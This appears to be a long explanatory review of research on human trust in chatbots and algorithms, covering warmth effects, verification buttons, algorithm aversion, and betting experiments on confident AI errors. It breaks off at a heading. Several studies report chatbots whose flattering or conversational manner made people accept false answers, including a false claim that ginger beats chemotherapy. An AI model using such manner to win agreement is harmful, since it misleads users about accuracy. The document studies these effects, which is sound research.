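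Yazan and colleagues propose that web search didn't help because people were anchored to the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and stopped searching once they found a page that agreed with it. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because the extension didn't record what the pages said. A simpler explanation is that the researchers took the wrong options from common misleading search results, so people who searched were likely to find support for the wrong answer.

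Search does seem to help with other material. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) randomly assigned 560 people to judge AI-generated content with fixed search results, their own searches, or no search results. Both groups with search results rated hallucinated (made-up) content as less accurate than the group without them did. Those who ran their own searches also rated genuine content as more accurate, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything. Because the study assigned people at random, it is better evidence about the effect of searching than the correlations in Yazan and colleagues' data, although it measured ratings and not which answers people adopted.

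Searching online can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which it made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Whether a search helps probably depends a lot on the results.

Knowing more about AI may help people judge what they find. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, even though they didn't check more often. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants were better at evaluating the chatbot's answers and the pages they opened.

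### What a warm manner changed

The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional language, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants rated its warmth at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the neutral version.

The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 40% chance of agreeing to about 58%. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed the usual threshold for significance, though Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers and call this especially consequential. The most natural interpretation is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That would also explain why warmth had no significant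 effect on accuracy in an experiment where the chatbot was right half the time.

Even the overall effect of warmth is uncertain, since it wasn't statistically significant with right and wrong answers combined (p = 0.077). The statistical models also adjust for trust, confidence and perceived difficulty, which people rated after reading the warm or neutral answers. If warmth changed those ratings, adjusting for them could distort the estimate of its effect, even though the researchers assigned warmth at random.

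Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four of them disliked it. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influences people subconsciously. They could be right, but people also leave many conscious reasons out of short survey answers.

### False health claims in a friendly conversation

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) is a stronger test of how a chatbot's manner affects belief. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in reply. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, and people found the more conversational version more credible.

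Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and feeling. A conversational reply makes people less likely to think of this assumption, which removes one of their usual reasons for doubt. The effect appeared after one exchange, before anyone could judge the assistant by its record of right and wrong answers.

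They also randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the assistant:

- no way to verify the information
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a verification button that people could click if they wanted to
- a verification button that they had to click before continuing

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to verify did so. Each of the four groups had roughly 120 people, so that is probably somewhat fewer than 60. Those who clicked to verify trusted the assistant less and were less likely to accept the false claims. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust.

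People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not have caused their lower trust. The group that had to click gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers decided who would verify. McVerry doesn't separate these two groups when reporting the fall in trust among people who clicked.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show whether the tool would also make people doubt true claims. The button was more convenient than most real checks because it sat beside the answer. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot supplied links too, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened.

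The icon's weak effect fits with *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot gave 508 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. People's prior attitudes mattered more than a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data, which had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

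Fluent language may have a similar effect to a conversational manner. In a 2026 study by communication scientists at Radboud University, people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's summary, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. According to the summary's headline, fluency made the inaccurate chatbot as credible as the accurate one. Equal ratings could also mean that people neither noticed the errors nor cared about eloquence. Ratings of a curt chatbot that gave wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

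A chatbot's manner doesn't always have a clear effect on trust. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. Trust didn't differ significantly between them (p = 0.06), although people's impressions of the chatbots' competence varied more. Manner can clearly make false answers more credible in some settings, but there is less evidence that it changes which answers people adopt, and most of that evidence comes from the uncertain warmth result.

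### How often people question answers in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching, and may check answers more than they would at home. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied 98,007 real conversations from 2023 to 2025. Some were ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share with researchers, and others were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity and had been posted publicly by users.

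Biswas and Lin looked at what users wrote immediately after an answer. They counted a reply as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed a correction. If the user simply carried on, they counted the answer as accepted. Among 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

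This share covers only chatbot answers that got a reply, because Biswas and Lin could not study cases where someone read the answer and closed the window. Many of those people presumably accepted the answer, which would make the true rate of verification lower. On the other hand, someone who looked up the answer elsewhere, found that it was right and carried on would count as accepting it without checking. A language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" or "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

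Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak form of verification, because the answer comes from the system that may have made the mistake. Users often had little else to rely on. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a visible web address. This gap is partly due to the saved conversations not always preserving the links that users saw.

The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of whether people would question it. When a chatbot expressed uncertainty, users were slightly more likely to check the answer (a relative risk ratio of 1.10, with accepting it as the baseline) or challenge it (1.04). Refusals were much more strongly associated with both checking (1.83) and challenging (2.09). These are correlations, and answers that express uncertainty may also be worse answers. Biswas and Lin could predict users' reactions better from the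 opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation than from features of the answer, but neither set of predictors did much better than chance.

As in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a minority did much of the questioning. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, in the most sceptical tenth, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). This could reflect the task as much as the person. If a chatbot's suggested fix doesn't work, the user finds out straight away and has a reason to object.

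Questioning one answer also did little to make people question the next. Across all conversations, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of that gap arose because users were more sceptical throughout some conversations than others. Within a conversation, the estimated effect ranged from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 8, depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

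## Forecasting experiments: avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Chatbot users often never find out which answers were wrong, so we can learn little from their conversations about how they would react if they knew. In older experiments, researchers showed people an algorithm's errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed people how far off a statistical model's forecasts were, then asked them to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model's errors were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human. The paper named this effect algorithm aversion, but later studies have narrowed the conclusions that can be drawn from it.

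### Betting on a model or on yourself

The 361 people in Study 1 played the part of business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and work experience, and guessed the student's percentile among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, reputation and later career. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

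Chance decided what each person saw first:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the true percentile after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's alongside their own, with the true percentiles.

Everyone then made ten more forecasts. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

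The other four studies varied this design. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human group and tested three payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b had people rank US states by number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. Study 4 returned to the business-school task, but people chose between the model and another participant.

The model did better than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the business-school task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In Study 3b, people would have earned an average of 49 cents by betting on the model and 30 cents by betting on themselves.

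### Who chose the model

Study 3b was the largest, with 1,036 people. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its data, gives the number in each group who chose the model:

| Group | Saw the model's errors | Saw their own errors | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Human | No | Yes | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model | Yes | No | 111 of 253 (44%) |
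| Model and human | Yes | Yes | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57% of people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly affect what people chose. But 43% of those who hadn't seen the model perform also rejected it, so seeing it err explains only about a quarter of the rejections among people who saw it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm aversion must have other causes too.

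The next table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model perform. Except for the 16-point drop in Study 3b, the drops are estimates from the published test statistics and could be off by a point or two.

| Study | Task | Alternative to the model | Saw the model do better | Drop in share choosing the model | Drop among those who saw it do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
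| 1 | Business school | Self | 61 of 90 | 40 points | 33 points |
| 3a | Airlines | Self | 92 of 99 | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| 3b | Airlines | Self | 230 of 255 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 | Business school | Another participant | 60 of 89 | 24 points | 17 points |

The effect was largest in the task where the model's advantage was hardest to see. About a third of the model-and-human group in Study 1 had just seen themselves do at least as well as the model, so they had some reason to trust their own forecasts. The airline studies are a cleaner test of whether people reject a model that is plainly better, and the effect in them was fairly modest. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b to check that Study 3a wasn't a fluke, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

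### Did people judge the model more harshly?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their main evidence is how people rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In Study 3b, average confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.34 among people who had seen the model perform. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.92 in the control group and 2.78 among those who had seen how they performed, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. The researchers didn't match the size of the errors, but the human's were larger on average, which makes it more striking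 that people lost less confidence in the human.

Other answers look less like a double standard. In Study 3b, people estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right. The control group estimated 30 for the model and 17 for themselves. People who had seen the model's performance estimated 15 for the model, and people who had seen their own performance estimated 8 for themselves. Both estimates were about half the control group's, but still far above the true figures of 6 for the model and 2 for people.

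Much of the lost confidence was justified. In Study 1, the control group expected the model to come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, and people who had watched it forecast expected 28%. The payouts imply that the actual rate was about 18%. The business-school model's forecasts were off by 22 or 23 percentiles on average, only slightly better than answering "50th percentile" every time, which would be off by about 25 if the students were evenly spread. Participants' own forecasts were off by about 27.

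The bets are harder to justify, because people often bet on themselves despite having more confidence in the model. In Study 3b, 58% of those who had seen both forecasters did so, though on average they were more confident in the model (3.36 against 2.90). Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. It seems that people had to be clearly more confident in the model to bet on it, and that seeing it make mistakes narrowed the difference.

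People gave all of these ratings after placing their bets, so some may have rated the model lower to justify their bets. This weakens the statistical analysis in which Dietvorst and colleagues treat lost confidence as the reason people abandoned the model.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

There is only weak evidence that people expect machines to be almost perfect, which is half of a popular explanation for why they avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. The other half is that they think a machine that makes mistakes is broken for good. The control group in Study 3b expected far too much of the model, but they expected only 30 exact answers out of 50, and people overestimated themselves by an even larger factor. If the model had fallen far short of expectations, the participants who watched it should have said so. In Study 3a, they rated its performance relative to their expectations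 at 2.99 (model group) and 3.11 (model-and-human group) on a scale from 1 to 5, or about as expected. However, they may have forgotten by then what they had expected.

Participants thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, contrary to the related idea that people choose human forecasts because they think only a human could get one exactly right. Among people in Study 3b who thought the model more likely to be perfect than they were, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. That 8-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap in the whole sample, so beliefs about perfection may account for part of the effect, but not all of it.

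Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since proposed another explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they suggest that people tolerate very bad human forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, especially when outcomes are uncertain. This seems to conflict with the 2015 ratings, in which people thought the model was more likely to be perfect, but it may hold for other tasks.

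There is better evidence for the second half, the belief that machines can't learn. In the 2015 studies, people rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people trusted algorithms less because they assumed algorithms couldn't learn from their mistakes. Showing people that an algorithm's performance had improved over time made them trust it more and choose it more often. They might have been responding only to its higher recent accuracy, so the researchers also tried changing nothing but the algorithm's name, to one that suggested learning, and this helped as well.

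*Watch Me Improve* (2021) reports a similar result. People relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, and their reliance differed only once they were familiar with the advisers and had seen them err. Showing people that an adviser could learn was enough to offset the effect of familiarity.

The all-or-nothing bet may also have discouraged people from using the algorithm. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Chatbot users have this kind of control, because they can accept one answer and change or ignore the next.

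### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a seemingly opposite result. They gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured the weight of advice, where 1 means full adoption.

| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photo | 0.45 | 0.30 |
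| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues described the romantic-attraction experiment to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the outcome. The researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible, because participants in these experiments never learned whether the advice was good. Like the control groups in the 2015 paper, they hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues make this point, and complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

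The experiments also differed in how much of the decision people had to give up. Someone weighing advice can move a little way towards it, but participants in the 2015 studies had to hand the whole decision to one forecaster, and in most of those studies the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgment. To test whether that alternative affected the choice, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any past performance. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. People's high opinion of their own judgment probably explains some of their apparent distrust of machines.

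People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In the photo task, the advice was the average of 415 people's guesses and was off by only one pound, but people moved less than halfway towards it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and told others that their advice came from one person picked at random. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. According to the researchers, the ideal weights were 1 and 0.5, so people fell further short with the algorithm, even though they preferred it. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants, who gave it more weight.

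People don't always avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

### When feedback increases reliance

Seeing outcomes can even increase reliance. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. In half of the conditions, they learned after each couple whether the second date had happened. The AI was correct for about 79% of the couples it hadn't been trained on, and was more accurate than participants on average.

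Feedback raised the weight people gave to the AI's predictions by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The researchers call this weight "behavioural trust", but it measures reliance. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no reliable effect.

The increase is a little misleading, because feedback also made people's revisions more erratic. The share of revisions that overshot the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Overshooting raises the average weight even though the person hasn't adopted the AI's answer. People may have become bolder after noticing that every outcome was a yes or no. Feedback improved accuracy slightly in one experiment and had no significant effect on it in the other.

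The researchers also found that when people moved towards the AI's prediction and it turned out to be worse than their own first guess, they gave the AI less weight on the next couple of predictions. People who got no feedback, and so couldn't know they had been misled, showed no such drop. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the experiments took advice from a human, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

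Feedback may have had opposite effects in the two sets of experiments because people began with different expectations. A percentile forecast is nearly always at least slightly wrong, and the business-school model missed by far more than people had expected. An AI that picks the right side four times out of five may look better than people had expected. If feedback mostly makes people's opinions more accurate, it will lower their opinion of a forecaster they had overrated and raise it for one they had underrated. Neither team set out to test this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why people in the airline studies bet on themselves after seeing that the model was better.

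### Replications and present systems

*Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, describes a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of Study 3b. According to the notes, that study found an effect similar in size to the original 14 points.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found "very limited algorithm aversion" in two experiments on business forecasting after replacing the usual measure, which is modelled on the 2015 bet. The aversion they did find seemed to come mainly from selective attention, as people were more likely to notice when a human outperformed an algorithm than the reverse. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. Many moved towards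 the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

Neither of these studies tested people who ask a chatbot factual questions, and experiments with chatbots show little sign that users stop relying on them after a few mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, pay and immediate feedback didn't make people less likely to follow the AI's correct answers. Jones and colleagues' participants mostly kept following an assistant they rated as unreliable.

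People in the forecasting studies probably avoided the model after seeing it err partly because they could make their own forecast from the same facts. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question has much less to fall back on, even if a confident error has lowered their trust in the system.

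## A betting game: how trust falls and recovers after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) had people bet on an AI's answers 60 times in a row. Five confident errors near the start made people bet less for the rest of the session. The forecasting studies don't show how quickly trust falls or whether it returns, because people in them mostly chose between a model and a human only once.

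### Sixty invented questions

The researchers told 297 people that they were evaluating a question-answering system. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result and won or lost money. Sessions averaged about seven minutes.

The AI was simulated and the questions had no real answers. ChatGPT wrote trivia and maths questions that looked answerable but lacked a key fact. It also wrote two plausible answers to each question and labelled one correct. The researchers had first tried real questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, participants had little except the confidence score to guide them.

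On a normal item, the AI had a 70% chance of being right. It stated a confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with a stated confidence above 45% and rejected the rest would therefore have won about 91% of their bets.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the normal items "calibrated", but answers given at 60% confidence were always right. The rules that generated the scores imply a large expected calibration error, about 0.27. The paper gives 0.29%, but the percent sign seems to be a slip. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, even though they were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right.

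The control group saw 60 normal items. Two other groups saw 10 normal items, then 5 miscalibrated ones, then 45 more normal ones. The miscalibrated items were confident errors, given at 70–100% confidence, for one group and correct answers given at 10–40% confidence for the other. In either group, anyone who had learned to bet according to the AI's confidence score would have lost five bets in a row.

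### After five confident errors

People who saw the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also less accurate at judging the AI's answers (78% against 89%). However, a later table in the paper lists their accuracy after the errors as 86–90%, compared with 92% for the control group. The 78% may include the five errors, which most people probably believed.

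The groups had only 30 and 39 people, so a few habitually cautious bettors could have distorted the comparison. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also compared people's later bets with their own earlier ones, using a method called interrupted time series. In simplified form, the model is:

bet = starting level + trend × item number + step (after item 15) + error

The trend accounts for people's tendency to bet more as they get used to the game. The step is the sudden change that the trend doesn't explain. The researchers estimated the step at −1.4 cents (p < 0.05), so people bet 1.4 cents less after the errors than expected from their earlier bets.

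The −1.4 estimate may understate the drop, because the model counts the five errors as part of the "before" period, when people may already have started to bet less. The model also assumes the change is permanent, so the estimate can't show whether bets recovered. Average bets later in the session are better evidence of that.

### What a low bet means

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether the AI was right. Someone who was sure an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore means the person doubted their own judgment, possibly because they no longer believed the confidence score.

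The group that saw right answers given with low confidence supports this interpretation. All five of those answers were right, which improved the AI's record but made its confidence score look worse. This group still bet less than the control group (p < 0.001). If bets had mainly reflected trust in the AI's answers, they should have gone up.

The researchers conclude that confident errors damage trust more than right answers given with low confidence, and bets did fall more after confident errors. The difference in earnings was small, though. After the miscalibrated items, people won about 4.0 cents per question if they had seen confident errors and 4.2 cents if they had seen unconfident right answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. The reported significance tests compare each of these two groups only with the control group.

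Doubts about a confidence score can also spread to the answers themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photos with help from an AI. Every version of the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. The 126 participants in the first experiment got no feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the overconfidence, and the group as a whole trusted it as much as others trusted the well-calibrated version.

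In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers revealed whether each answer was right and told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. Trust in the well-calibrated AI barely differed (5.0 against 5.2), although people had seen it make just as many errors. This suggests that the misleading confidence, more than the errors, made people trust the predictions less. But being told that the AI was overconfident may have affected trust more than anything people saw for themselves. The extra information reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI but increased under-reliance, so people did not do significantly better overall.

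Dhuliawala and colleagues tried to predict the size of each bet. Predictions based only on the AI's current confidence were off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than the 3.2-cent error from always predicting the same amount. Adding the person's earlier bets and results reduced the error to 2.0 cents. The researchers conclude that past interactions are key to predicting trust. But people also differ in how much they like to bet, so their earlier bets would help predict later ones even if the AI's behavior had no effect.

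### From one error to nine

To see how many errors it takes to damage trust, the researchers varied the number of confident errors that followed the first ten items:

| Confident errors | People | Step in bet (cents) | Average bet, to item 40 | Average bet, after item 40 | Judged correctly, to item 40 | Judged correctly, after item 40 | Cents won per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
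| 1 | 27 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets (p = 0.24). The estimate was in the expected direction, and with only 27 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests that one confident error in a long run of answers does limited damage to trust.

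Bets dropped most after five errors and somewhat less after seven and nine, though that difference could be chance in groups of 30. Winnings fell further with more errors because people became worse at judging the AI's answers. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people who saw five errors lost money mostly by betting less, while those who saw nine lost it mostly by misjudging answers.

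After nine confident errors in a row, some people may have started to treat high confidence as a sign that the AI was wrong. That would have been sensible at the time but would have lost them money once the AI returned to normal. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 84% later in the session, as one would expect if they gradually stopped doing this.

Accuracy recovered in all groups with five or more errors, but bets hardly did. After item 40, people who had seen five errors judged 90% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less.

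### Whether distrust spread to other questions

In a further experiment, 62 people saw a mixture of trivia and maths questions, each labelled by type. Half saw confident errors only on trivia, and the other half only on maths. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on the type of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other type. Distrust spread to the other type, but the effect there was only a little over half as large.

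That seems reasonable when a single system answers two kinds of question. Errors in maths are some evidence of how dependable its confidence scores are in general, but stronger evidence of how dependable they are in maths. The loss of trust might spread less with real questions, where people have their own ideas about what AI is good at.

### Is the lasting drop irrational?

Suppose a learner starts with no idea how accurate the AI is, so that every level of accuracy seems equally likely (a uniform prior). If the learner then counts every item equally, the best estimate of the AI's accuracy after each answer is:

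estimate = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

The top row of the table applies this to the group with five confident errors, assuming the AI got exactly 70% of normal items right. The bottom row does the same for a learner who counts only answers given with at least 70% confidence, the range the confident errors fell in. About 26% of normal answers were in that range, and all of those were right.

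| What the learner counts | After 10 items | After the five errors | At the end | At the end with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Answers with at least 70% confidence | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The learner who counts all answers almost fully recovers, with a final estimate only 8% lower than it would have been without the errors. By this benchmark, real people overreacted, since their bets late in the session were 22% lower than the control group's.

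The learner who watches the confidence score has good reason to stay wary. High confidence had always meant a right answer until it failed five times in a row, and even after 45 more items, the learner's final estimate is 24% lower than it would have been without the errors. That is close to the 22% drop in bets. The match may be a coincidence, since bets aren't probabilities, but a lasting drop of this size needn't be irrational. After five errors, this learner would need about nine normal items to think again that a high-confidence answer was more likely right than wrong. After nine errors, it would need about 24, which may help explain why accuracy was slow to recover in the group that saw nine errors.

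Neither learner allows for changes in the AI. A person might reasonably think that something had broken and been fixed, and go back to betting as before, or they might worry that it would break again.

The bets late in the session are harder to justify. By then, people in the five-error group were judging nine answers in ten correctly and getting feedback on every one, so they had good evidence that they could again tell when the AI was right. People would have maximized their expected winnings by betting the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong, but even the control group bet less. People evidently disliked the risk of losing, and a run of losses may have made them more cautious without changing what they believed about the AI.

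### Do errors count for more than successes?

Psychologists often describe trust in machines as slow to build and quick to lose. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 picture-recognition questions. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A right recommendation raised trust by 1 to 2 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 4 to 5.

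The fact that errors move trust further than successes is not enough to show that people overreact to machines' mistakes, because the learner described above would show the same pattern. If the learner expects an aid to be right 80% of the time, an error surprises them more than a success does, and should move their estimate four times as far. In Yang and colleagues' closest comparisons, errors moved trust about three times as far as successes.

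Final trust also roughly matched the aid's real accuracy. It averaged 57 when the aid was 70% accurate, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%.

Other results fit the learner less well. When people had the right answer at first and the aid then recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to it and 3.7 if they didn't. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, so people seem to have judged it partly by whether its error had hurt them. A right recommendation also raised trust more when the person had been wrong at first (1.9 points) than when they had been right (1.2). Yang and colleagues count this as a bias too, but a right answer may be better evidence of ability when the question is hard.

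Averages can also hide large differences between people. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people look for threats in drone photos with help from a detector that was right 62–70% of the time. They fitted a version of the learner to each person's 100 trust ratings, letting successes and failures carry different weights, and sorted people into three groups:

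- 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that followed the model closely. On average, they gave successes slightly more weight than failures.
- 25 "disbelievers" had very low trust and gave failures about 15 times as much weight as successes.
- 14 "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down in ways the model couldn't predict.

The names are a little misleading, because the model fitted the disbelievers' ratings almost as well as the Bayesians'. Disbelievers also seem to have distrusted the detector from the start. Their estimated initial trust was about 0.18, compared with 0.64 for the Bayesians, so errors probably explain only part of their low ratings.

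Disbelievers checked the photos themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesians. Checking took time away from a second task that participants had to do at the same time, so the disbelievers ended up with lower total scores.

### First impressions and domain knowledge

For a learner who counts every item equally, the order of right and wrong answers doesn't change the final estimate. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether order affects people's trust. They showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people with at least a year of university entomology and to novices, who were mostly computing students. A simulated classifier labelled 19 pictures correctly and 21 incorrectly. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7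 after every five pictures.

The order of correct and incorrect labels affected only the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust, which fell as the classifier made errors. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly once the classifier got everything right. One of them noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Novices trusted the classifier in either order and overestimated its accuracy.

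Nourani and colleagues report that average trust over the eight ratings was higher among knowledgeable people who saw correct labels first. That isn't evidence of bias, because the learner's average would also be higher with the correct labels first (about 0.75, against 0.21 with the errors first), even though it ends at 0.48 in either order. The estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy that participants gave at the end of the experiment are better evidence. Knowledgeable people gave higher estimates if they had seen the correct labels first, though everyone had seen the same 40 pictures.

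Novices may have seemed more forgiving because they didn't notice the errors. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, so people who couldn't identify the animals had little chance of spotting the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest novices might react as knowledgeable participants did if they could recognize mistakes.

Later studies partly support the idea that early errors do more damage. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which a large early error caused a substantial, lasting drop in reliance on an algorithm, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. When people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions, as chatbot users do, timing no longer made a significant difference.

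Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors could reduce trust more than early ones. Their 364 participants played military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. For most of them, the AI made one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous. Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. A severe error at the end lowered average trust to 2.72, but a mild one did no visible harm. Individual comparisons were statistically significant only in the military scenario.

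These results don't necessarily conflict with Nourani and colleagues' findings. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last image, so a late error was fresh in people's minds and no correct answers followed to restore their trust. Several participants who saw the error first said their opinion of the AI had improved as it kept answering correctly. Participants also saw only one error, whereas those in Nourani and colleagues' study saw 21 in a row.

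### Slow and fast recovery

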